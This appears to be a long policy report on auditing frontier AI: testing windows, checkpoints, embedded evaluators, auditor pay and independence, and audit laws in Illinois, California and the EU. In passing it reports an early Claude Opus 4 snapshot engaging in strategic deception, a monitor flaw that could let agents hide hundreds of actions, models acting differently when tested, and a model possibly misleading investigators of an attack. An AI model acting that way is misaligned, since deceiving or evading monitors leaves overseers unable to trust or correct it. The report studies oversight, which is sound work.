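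Developers' own safety rules typically have two stages too, but the second has a different purpose. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the developer first tests whether a model has crossed a threshold, such as being able to give substantial help with a biological weapon. If it has, the developer adds safeguards and tests whether they reduce the risk enough. A deep audit under triage might find that a flagged system is safe after all, whereas developers in their second stage accept that the model has the dangerous ability and test the safeguards against it. If a developer wrongly places a model below the threshold, the model may therefore miss out on the safeguards as well as the extra testing. Disagreements such as the one between METR and Anthropic over the early warning threshold are important for this reason, even when both sides think the present risk is low.

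### Targeted and random inspections

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) tested whether pollution inspectors do better when they choose their own targets. The researchers worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India, which normally had wide freedom to choose which factories to inspect. For a randomly chosen group of factories, they raised the number of inspections to the required minimum. Inspectors became more than twice as likely to visit these factories and to cite them for violations. But they were no more likely to find factories that emitted at least five times the legal limit, and average pollution did not fall significantly.

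The regulator had already been using what it knew to visit the worst polluters, and it mostly kept its heavy penalties for them. Many of the extra visits therefore uncovered violations it was unlikely to punish. The researchers estimated that inspections the regulator chose cut pollution more than the same number of random ones would have.

This supports targeting deep audits if auditors have good information about where to target them. Gujarat's inspectors could measure chimney emissions, and they knew many of the factories from earlier visits. AI auditors have a shorter record to draw on, and a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Some random deep audits would at least stop developers from assuming that a system will escape further scrutiny once it passes the screen.

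Random deep audits would be an expensive way to find what the screen missed. In the worked example, 86 systems pass the first screen, and on average 0.5 of them are dangerous. Deep audits of five of these systems, chosen at random, would cost $5 million and have about a 3% chance of finding a dangerous one. A cheaper way to check the screen is to run it on models with planted faults, like those in the auditing games, and count how many it flags.

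## Testing windows, release dates and how long findings stay valid

An auditor with enough money and good methods also needs time with the model. The testing window runs from the auditor's first access to the model to the date its findings are due. The developer usually controls both dates, since it decides when to grant access and when to release the model.

### How long testers have had

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given testers six months with GPT-4 but only days with o3, a model it was about to release. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). People involved said the tests had become less thorough, and sources blamed competition with Meta, Google and xAI. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, Johannes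 Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, replied that automation had made testing more efficient and the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Not every tester had only days. METR spent 15 days testing o3 and the smaller o4-mini according to OpenAI, and three weeks according to METR. Both figures appear in miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list that an AI model compiled from public documents and a person spot-checked. The table shows the list's 2025 and 2026 entries that state how long an outside evaluator had. CAISI is the US government's counterpart to AISI, and SecureBio is a biosecurity nonprofit.

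| Model | Release | Evaluator | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI and Apollo Research | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
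| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | CAISI | One week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | CAISI | One week |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Many developers and evaluators don't disclose how long testing lasted, so these windows may not be typical. METR had o1-preview for six days in September 2024 and GPT-5 for three weeks eleven months later, so the windows haven't steadily shrunk. GPT-4 looks more like an exception than the start of a decline. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts about seven months before that launch, though it didn't state how long each expert had the model.

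Even when evaluators get a model well before its release, they may have less time to test it than the release date suggests. METR received its first version of GPT-5 on July 10, 2025, 20 working days before the release on August 7. Under the EU's code of practice, 20 working days is enough for most evaluations. But METR shared preliminary results on August 1, so it had about 16 working days to produce them.

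Some evaluators get no testing window. In September 2026 Anthropic reportedly released Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI early access, the first time it had excluded the institute from its pre-release tests. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, a spokesperson for the UK's Cabinet Office said that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. Miles Brundage called Anthropic's decision a "worrying precedent". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute that depends on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth".

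### What fits in days, weeks and months

According to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only obvious weaknesses. They can run public tests and try basic prompting, but they usually lack the time to write new tests, build a harness suited to the model or repeat failed runs. With four weeks or more, they can design and debug their own tests and repeat them often enough for reliable statistics.

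Testing time grows proportionally faster than the window because preparation takes a fixed amount of time. Suppose an evaluator needs four working days to connect the tools and repair faulty runs. A five-day window then leaves one day for testing, while a 20-day window, four times as long, leaves 16.

A narrow question and good access can make up for a short window. From July 21 to August 11, 2026, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. They could read OpenAI's code and documentation and talk to some of its technical staff. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitor, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Earlier that year, a METR employee had also found several vulnerabilities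 in Anthropic's monitoring in three weeks, according to METR's *Updates*.

Other work takes months whatever access the auditor has, such as timing people on month-long tasks. An auditor checking whether a company follows its release procedure has to wait for several releases or reconstruct past ones from records and interviews.

### When the tested version differs from the released one

Developers often keep training a model while outsiders test it, so evaluators may receive a checkpoint, a version saved partway through training. A former technical employee of OpenAI told the Financial Times that testing checkpoints was bad practice. OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. In reply to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, OpenAI said that outside assessors of o3 had received both early checkpoints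 and the final launch candidates.

Outsiders test versions ranging from early to nearly final. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4, a near-final checkpoint of GPT-5.4 and a representative final checkpoint of GPT-5.5. Apollo found that the Opus 4 snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. A warning that early gives the developer time to change the model, but after those changes the finding no longer describes what customers get. A clean result on an early checkpoint is less useful, because later training may add the ability that the evaluator didn't find.

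Safeguards can also change late. Before releasing GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI changed its safeguards to fix a problem with jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's defenses. It said its own outside testers had confirmed that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. AISI could not properly test that final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), so the public had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked.

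A longer window can make this problem worse. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model may change so much over 20 working days that the tested version no longer resembles the released one. An auditor could build and debug the tests on early checkpoints, then rerun the most important ones on the launch version. The developer would have to stop changing the model for the last few days of testing, which may delay the release.

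An auditor can also build a margin into a conclusion so that it still holds after ordinary model updates. When METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it estimated the most that OpenAI's models might be able to do over the next six months and asked whether that would be dangerous. Such a conclusion fails if progress is much faster than the trend, and an auditor can't offer one once models are close to the danger threshold.

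Auditors also need to tie a finding to the document they read. METR (2026) did this in its review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Opus 4.6, and promised another review if changes to the public text affected its opinion.

### Evidence on deadlines from drug approval

No study appears to have tested whether shorter windows cause AI auditors to miss more faults. The best-known evidence on deadlines comes from medicine. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the agency aims to decide on most applications by a set date. The target is six months after the application for priority drugs and has been ten or twelve months for others.

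In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that the deadlines had bunched the FDA's decisions into the weeks just before they were due. They then compared drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times.

| Later problem | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
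| New black-box warning (the FDA's most serious) | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer stopped selling at least one form of the drug | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

An odds ratio of 5.5 means the odds of withdrawal were 5.5 times as high for drugs approved just before a deadline. The intervals are wide because few drugs had such problems. FDA staff replied in the same journal that the data contained errors and that their own analysis did not support the conclusion. Carpenter and his co-authors corrected the data and maintained that the association held. The table gives the original article's uncorrected figures, which are better evidence that a link exists than of its size.

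The study was also observational, and the deadlines were not randomly assigned. Reviewers may take longer over difficult applications, so a drug that reached the last two months might have been riskier from the start.

The most likely lesson for AI is that a reviewer two days from a fixed deadline may decide that an unanswered question matters less than it did a month earlier. An AI evaluator with only a week to test a model faces at least as much pressure. The comparison is otherwise loose. The FDA can refuse approval or ask for more data, while most AI evaluators can only report what they found. A drug also stays the same after approval, while a developer can fix an AI model after release or make it more dangerous. The size of the effect in drug reviews therefore can't be used to estimate its size in AI audits. The drug evidence still supports letting auditors report that they have not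 finished, as Apollo in effect did with Opus 4.6, rather than making them choose between a pass and a fail by the release date.

### Careful results that arrive late

The opposite failure is a thorough study of a model that most users have since replaced. In the summer of 2025, researchers ran a randomized trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. They gave 77 participants access to AI models and let the other 76 use only the internet. Both groups attempted laboratory tasks that together imitate producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers published the results in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

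Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the whole workflow, so the trial found no significant benefit from AI. But the AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have slightly reduced people's chances or more than doubled them. The trial was slow and expensive, but the range was still wide because so few people completed the work.

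By February the result applied to old models. Epoch AI has put the median time a model stays in the lead at about seven weeks. At that rate, the leading model would have changed three or four times in the roughly six months between the end of the trial and its publication.

Reviews of documents can also come late. METR published its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on May 8. It published its review of the August report's section on automated research on November 5. That review covered models from mid-July, and Anthropic had since released Opus 5.5 on September 22.

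Late results can still help developers interpret quick written tests on later models. Developers can compare the laboratory trial with the scores the same models got on the quick tests, and so learn how much practical help a high score implies. But a slow study cannot inform the release of the model it examines, so a company that needs an answer by next week has to rely on faster, less certain evidence.

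### Reviews at different speeds

An accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks, so Brundage and colleagues propose checking things more often the faster they change. Auditors would examine what changes slowly, such as governance and safety culture, in periodic deep reviews. A major release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review. Software would continuously monitor whatever changes fastest, such as how a model responds to customers' programs and which settings are active.

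Each finding would list the conditions it depends on and lapse when one of them no longer holds. Suppose an auditor concludes that a filter stops a certain attack as long as the model has no internet access. If the company connects the model to the internet, a program that compares the live settings with the list can withdraw the finding the same day, without new tests. Someone would still have to repeat the tests to find out whether the model is still safe.

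METR has begun something like periodic assessments. According to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR ran one risk assessment exercise from February to March 2026 and another from August to October. Six months between starting dates is reasonable for studying how a company makes decisions, but far too long to cover each new model.

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows why reviews triggered by an event are difficult. OpenAI first gave two METR employees and a Redwood researcher two days on its premises, then invited them back twice, for six days in total. The researchers had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described as significantly worse than that of human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's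 "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). A company and its auditor could avoid some of these problems by agreeing in advance how much time and access the auditor will get after a serious incident.

Continuous monitoring is useful only if the monitor works. The vulnerabilities that METR and Redwood found at OpenAI were in a continuous monitoring system, which OpenAI was expanding while they tested it. Their findings cover the system as it was on July 21. OpenAI says it has since fixed every vulnerability that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes when they published in October. Auditors therefore need to attack the monitor periodically and check the fixes.

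### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer's company, avoid much of the delay before a test because they already have laptops, clearance and knowledge of the company. They can also follow a model through training instead of first getting access to it a week before release.

OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research and Anthropic's with METR, both from the autumn of 2026, take different approaches.

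| | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| **Team** | Six people for four months | Six people |
| **Access** | Agreed models, periods and questions | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk teams |
| **Talking to staff** | Employees whom OpenAI has approved | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues |
| **What the company may withhold** | Material that is technically hard to share, sensitive for security or a trade secret | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture |
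| **Publication** | OpenAI may ask to redact confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavorable | Anthropic may redact narrow categories but cannot veto findings |
| **Comment on redactions** | Apollo may explain how they affect its conclusions | METR may dispute them in public |

Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for undermining their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behavior, that it has not happened in internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo plans one report on training and another on the rest. It can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores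 externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) adds that Apollo will see training code and data, records of some training processes and intermediate versions of models.

OpenAI's other three agreements are narrower or less definite. METR may set its own priorities, but only within one large training run, and OpenAI acknowledges that this is less than METR had proposed. METR and OpenAI have yet to agree on the scope of a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring. Transluce has six weeks and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second period of about eight weeks in early 2027, when Transluce would also study how test results affect decisions to release a model. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but objects that none of the four evaluators will check whether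 OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for outside evaluators, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Evaluators in the first tier investigate narrow questions and need permission to publish. SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the second tier receive more information and can publish without permission, subject to redactions they can challenge. The third tier adds employee-level access, and METR is the only evaluator in it. Most evaluators at Anthropic may therefore end up with much less freedom than METR.

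### Objections to embedding

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited AI companies, expects embedded auditors to befriend the staff they examine and then find it hard to criticize them. The auditors get a desk and a badge, and they go for drinks with the staff on Fridays. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that the arrangement is "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

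Anthropic compares METR's employee-level access to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners permanently inside the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. The comparison shows that the practice is workable, but METR is at Anthropic by invitation, whereas bank examiners have legal authority. Rotating METR's staff would limit personal loyalty, but each new person would have to learn how the company works. OpenAI's short pilots have the same advantage and drawback.

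Mother Jones, whose parent organization is suing OpenAI over copyright, objects that OpenAI often approves each member of the outside teams and chooses which employees they may question. If an unapproved employee approaches Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio. An employee who wants to report a problem discreetly may therefore stay silent.

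Three safety researchers recently fired by OpenAI also criticized the terms. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said that in his last week he had watched outside auditors bargain for small improvements in access that Altman had already promised in public. OpenAI reportedly fired the three over information shared during a safety collaboration with outsiders. Mowshowitz thinks the firings, justified or not, could make the remaining staff more cautious with evaluators.

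The sharpest disagreement is over the right to redact. Chiodo told Krywko that a company that reserves this right in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Amodei has said that Anthropic could not redact a finding just because it was unfavorable. Edwards replies that companies will decide on redactions for political and commercial reasons. A rule to prevent this is hard to write because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. For example, a method that makes training much faster is valuable to competitors and also affects how soon a model might become dangerous.

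The terms have improved in one respect. After the summer test of OpenAI's monitoring, the company received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary, and the evaluators could not reveal what OpenAI had removed. Apollo's agreement, by contrast, lets it explain how redactions limit its conclusions. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR tries to mark each place where it relied on evidence the public cannot see, so that readers know which conclusions they have to take on trust.

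Evaluators do not claim that these arrangements amount to oversight. METR warned the public not to treat its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol as formal accountability, because OpenAI could legally have blocked some of the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues suggest that regulators should in some cases receive the full report. An official who read both the full and redacted versions could tell whether a redaction protected a trade secret or hid a problem.

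## Who pays the auditor and who is qualified to do the work

Companies in most industries choose and pay their own auditors, and AI developers usually do the same. Auditors who need the company's goodwill to get their next job aren't independent, even if they have good terms on access and redaction.

### How payment can make an audit shallower

A developer that chooses its own auditor can get a shallow audit without anyone acting dishonestly. If five honest firms differ in how much access they demand and how hard they search, the developer only has to pick the least demanding one. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, told Jefferson Public Radio that AI audits could repeat the mistakes of the bond-rating business. Before the 2008 financial crisis, bond sellers could in effect shop for the rating they wanted.

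Price competition also favors auditors who do less, because a buyer can compare prices much more easily than depth. In the earlier example, six people working for 11 weeks cost about $317,000. At the same rates, a rival that sends four people for eight weeks can bid about $154,000 for less than half the work. If neither team finds anything, their reports may read much the same. A developer that wants to learn about its own risks would still pay for the deeper audit, but one that mainly wants a document to show customers or a court would not. California's SB 813 strengthens the second motive. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, if someone sues over harm caused by a model, the company's audit under the law is relevant to the case, though not conclusive.

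An auditor who has bid low and has to finish before a launch will prefer terms of engagement that set a scope that is cheap to cover, such as one model and the developer's own test results. If the auditor later finds a lead outside that scope, they have to ask the client for more money and access to follow it.

Hoping for a renewed contract can affect what an auditor writes. If an auditor hopes for $2 million of future work from a client, and a harsh report would cut the chance of getting it by 20 percentage points, the report costs the auditor $400,000 in expected income. The auditor may be able to protect that income without lying, by skipping a follow-up test of an ambiguous result or calling a significant weakness minor. Readers of the report would be unlikely to notice either choice.

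Auditors also have reputations to protect, and one who passes a model that later causes great damage may lose every client. But this risk only discourages careless work if the failure becomes public and people can trace it to poor auditing. If 2% of models have a serious fault, an auditor who passes every model without checking it will be right 98% of the time.

### Evaluators that take no fees

METR's policy is to decline payment from developers for its evaluations, although it accepts free model access and computing credits. Government bodies such as AISI and CAISI rely on public money. Irregular is a business that sells security testing to developers. Many evaluators don't publish their contracts, so outsiders can't draw up a full list of who pays whom.

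Auditors that decline fees still face pressure from developers. In October 2026 Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs" so that the labs will keep working with them, CalMatters reported. METR's work depends on access, and a developer that dislikes a report can refuse to share its next model. Public funding doesn't remove this pressure either, because AISI also needs developers' cooperation to test models before release.

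Auditors also depend on AI companies when they accept free computing from them. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of credits from OpenAI, according to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). That is within the estimated price range for an entire limited audit. The investigators used the credits to run GPT-5.6 Sol, which read the agents' messages. A version of the same model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. Without the credits, they would have had to raise the money elsewhere or leave most of the 70,000 messages unread.

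### The trial in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether payment changes what auditors report comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which requires many factories to have private auditors measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 factories there. About half kept the usual system, in which each factory chose and paid its auditor.

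For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random. A central fund paid them a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of real work and a modest profit. A separate technical team revisited a random sample of factories and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings agreed with these re-checks.

Under the usual system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. They reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but 59% exceeded it in the re-checks. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. The factories they audited also cut their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction coming from the heaviest polluters.

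Duflo and colleagues introduced most of these changes together, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. A government that copied the central fund but left out the re-checks might get a much smaller improvement. The table shows how each feature might carry over to AI.

| Feature in Gujarat | Possible AI version | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Drawing lots among auditors qualified to examine a given risk | Some risks may have only one or two qualified teams |
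| Fixed fee from a central fund | A fund that developers pay into but do not control | AI audits vary too much in size for a single fee |
| Re-checks | A second team reruns a sample of the tests | The second team has to come from the same small group of experts |
| Extra pay for accuracy | Scoring auditors on models with planted faults | Skill at finding planted faults may not carry over to real ones |

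An AI audit regime could copy random assignment and central payment with few changes, but re-checks are harder to copy. In Gujarat, the second team could measure the same pollutant at the chimney and compare the result with a legal limit. AI has no equivalent measurement. If two teams disagree about whether a model is dangerous, one may have been careless, or it may have used a smaller token budget or a weaker harness. Re-checks would therefore be better at catching auditors who misreport results than those who choose easy tests.

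The trial also studied auditors who mostly knew how to take a reading but had reasons to report a false one, so it offers little evidence that better incentives would help auditors who don't know how to find faults.

### California's independence rules

California's AB 1405, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, regulates auditors who check whether companies' AI controls comply with state law. From January 1, 2029, nobody in California may sell or carry out such an audit without registering. Auditors may not take on an audit if a financial, business, employment or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, and they may not evaluate their own earlier work. They also may not assign anyone who was materially responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company in the previous 12 months.

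Each report must describe the audit's limitations, and auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. After an accident, an investigator could therefore see how much work the auditor did. If auditors break the rules, the state can remove them from its registry and refer them to the attorney general.

The weakness of these rules is that the audited company can still choose and pay its auditor. An ordinary fee and the hope of another next year probably don't count as a prohibited interest, since banning them would end most private auditing. The law also defines an audit narrowly, so a voluntary study of whether a model could help someone build a weapon may not count as one if state law doesn't require the controls being examined.

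The 12-month rule could exclude some of the few people who have the right skills. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI for three years, left in the summer of 2022 and later that year founded the group that became METR, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. Her group tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release in March 2023. A rule like California's might have barred her from any part of that work she had been responsible for at OpenAI. The rule is reasonable because former employees may be reluctant to criticize their own decisions, but its drawbacks are greater in a small field than in accounting.

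AB 1405 treats licensed accountants in good standing as already meeting some of its independence and reporting requirements. CalCPA (2026), the accountants' trade association in California, stresses that the profession already has licensing, ethics rules, quality controls and regulatory oversight. Its members would gain business from rules that favor them. Accountants' experience is useful for checking whether a company followed its release procedure, but it doesn't teach them to elicit a model's hidden abilities, so accounting firms would need to hire or work with technical specialists.

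### The California panel's proposals

On November 18, 2026, Newsom released an 85-page plan drawn up with four outside experts. One of its aims is to ensure that auditors assess risks accurately instead of performing "regulatory theater", as the L.A. Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) puts it. The plan includes mandatory standards and testing, as well as three proposals that concern auditors' independence. None of the three is law yet, and the legislature returns on December 7.

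The first is for the state to license independent verification organizations (IVOs) and revoke the licenses of those that lose their independence or expertise. An auditor that went easy on a client would then risk losing its license. Wiblin writes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the state would see evaluators' findings without redactions. Officials could then spot an auditor whose conclusions were milder than the evidence supported. But strict license requirements might leave very few auditors, lax ones would give weak firms official approval, and any requirements could go out of date. Albergotti (2026), in *US needs nimble approach to technological governance*, objects that laws like SB 813, which created the IVOs, become outdated almost immediately, and notes doubts about whether AI oversight is possible or affordable.

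The panel also suggests that California consider having officials assign audits to auditors, much as the researchers did in Gujarat. Developers could then no longer shop for a lenient auditor, and auditors would gain little by pleasing developers. If assignments came regardless of quality, auditors would lose a commercial reason to do good work, but the state could address this by giving more audits to those who do well in re-checks. Auditors would also come to depend mainly on officials for work, and a governor who wanted to attract or punish a developer might try to influence the choice of auditor. Assignment can't help if developers can turn the auditor away, so the state would have to make them grant access.

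The third proposal would add a surcharge to the fees that AI companies pay auditors and give the money to CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster. Legislators intended CalCompute to support safety testing as well as AI research, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. If auditors could use it, they would depend less on free credits from the companies they investigate, although many tests of unreleased models would still have to run on the developer's computers.

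A surcharge makes deeper audits more expensive. At an illustrative rate of 10%, a developer would pay an extra $30,000 on a $300,000 audit and $100,000 on a $1 million one. A levy on developers' revenue or computing power would raise money without this effect. The surcharge also leaves the developer paying the auditor directly.

Siegel-Singh proposes that companies and governments pay into a common fund for evaluators, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. If contributions are voluntary, a large contributor could threaten to leave after an unwelcome report. A compulsory fund would avoid that, but legislators would have to create it and decide who controls the money.

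### Too few qualified people

A thorough audit requires several kinds of expertise. Guidelines by Matt O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues at the Center for Democracy and Technology list privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, bias and physical safety, and also call for examining incentives inside the company. Few organizations cover that range. METR had 20 employees in March 2024 and has probably grown since, but its team at Anthropic alone now has six people. Wiblin, who supports the California plan, says there aren't yet enough qualified independent evaluators to audit every developer in depth.

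Developers and governments recruit from the same small field. *Trust but Verify*, a study of how to put California's AI laws into practice by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), lists several contributors who had changed jobs by the time it appeared. One writer had joined Anthropic, another had joined California's Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser had joined OpenAI.

An early version of SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, would have required independent audits only from 2030, partly to give the young auditing industry time to grow. Legislators dropped the requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to a later analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. By contrast, the voluntary White House accord gave six companies about three months to hire an external auditor.

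If demand for audits grows faster than the number of auditors, each audit gets less expert time. Suppose 100 people are qualified and each can spend 44 weeks a year on audits, or 4,400 person-weeks in all. They could do 20 audits a year with 220 person-weeks each. If a new law raised the number of audits to 200 and the number of auditors stayed the same, each audit would get 22 person-weeks, a third of the 66 in the earlier example of a limited audit.

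Firms could fill the gap with beginners, but experienced auditors would have to supervise them. Beginners are also more likely to rely on checklists and standard tests, the parts of an audit that developers can most easily prepare for. Higher fees would eventually attract more people, but training them takes time, and recruits from developers may have to wait out the 12-month rule before auditing their old work.

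AI tools can help experts do more in limited time, as they did in the Hugging Face investigation. TNW reports that Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge was unimpressed by that example and said the field was using "unproven and currently flawed tools" to make up for far too little human time.

A government could phase in a mandate, starting with deep audits of a few leading developers and adding others as more auditors qualify, though this would leave smaller developers unexamined for a while. Wiblin would object to a slow start for the leading companies, because he thinks AI systems might be able to do essentially all the work of building their successors as early as the summer of 2027. An ordinary California law passed next year would not take effect until January 2028, so he favors a special session of the legislature so the rules take effect sooner. If he is right about the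 timing, shallow audits now may be more useful than deep ones in 2029, as long as readers know how shallow they are.

### Regulators' staff and budgets

Regulators need experts of their own to license auditors, assign them and check their work. AISI, the best resourced of the main government bodies, reported funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff in 2025. In 2024 the US Congress allowed up to $10 million for the US AI Safety Institute, which has since become CAISI. The EU AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models, had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many of them work on research and promoting the use of AI. All three may have grown since.

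The EU can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, set up in June 2026. The panel can formally alert the European Commission to a model that poses a concrete risk, which allows the Commission to open an investigation. The experts advise the Commission but don't replace full-time staff who can run tests.

A regulator with too few experts may end up checking auditors' paperwork instead of their findings. If a regulator oversaw 50 limited audits a year and repeated ten of them in full to check their findings, the repeats would cost $3 million to $6 million at the estimated price of a limited audit. That is 30% to 60% of the maximum Congress allowed the US institute for all its work in 2024.

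## What audit laws and agreements require

Illinois is the only US state that requires developers of frontier AI to have outside audits, and the requirement takes effect on January 1, 2028. California regulates auditors but lets each developer decide whether to hire one. The European Union's code of practice calls for outside evaluators before many releases, but companies can choose whether to sign it. Congress has not required audits, and its FRONTIER Act is still a bill.

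The table compares the main regimes. "Operations" are the calculations a computer performs to train a model. Laws use the number of operations as a rough measure of the model's power.

| Regime | Who is covered | What outsiders examine | How often | Time or depth | Who sets the standard | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Illinois SB 315** | Developers with revenue over $500 million and a model above 10²⁶ operations | Compliance, including with the developer's own safety plan | Yearly from 2028 | Unredacted material; apparently no minimum time | The developer writes the plan; the auditor follows accepted auditing standards | Penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
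| **California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act** | Much the same developers | Nothing required | No audit duty | None | The developer | Penalties for breaking the law, but no audit to trigger them |
| **California SB 813 and AB 1405** | Auditors, and developers that choose an audit | Controls needed to comply with state law | When the developer chooses | None so far | A state agency sets rules for auditors | The report lists fixes; a court may consider the audit |
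| **EU Code of Practice** | Signatories with models above 10²⁵ operations | The model's most serious risks | Before release and major updates, with exemptions | 20 working days as a guide | The developer sets risk limits within EU rules | No release until the risk is acceptable; possible fines or recall |
| **Federal executive order, June 2026** | Companies that volunteer | Advanced models, with a focus on cybersecurity | Before early release to partners | Up to 30 days | The government, in an unpublished framework | Nothing binding |
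| **White House accord, September 2026** | Six companies | Whether the company's controls work as intended | Not stated | None | The companies | A board committee sees to repairs; no legal penalty |

### Illinois: a yearly audit

Illinois legislators passed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, by 110 votes to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026. Mondaq reports that OpenAI endorsed the bill.

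The audit duty applies to large frontier developers, meaning companies that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Illinois bill counts later training, such as reinforcement learning, toward that total. Only a handful of models were above the compute threshold in mid-2026, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The law applies to a company anywhere in the world if people in Illinois can use its models.

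From 2028, each of these developers must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a written plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. These include any material risk that a model will kill or injure more than 50 people, cause over $1 billion in property damage, give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, or escape its developer's control. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, auditors have access to unredacted material, and the test is whether the developer "substantially complied".

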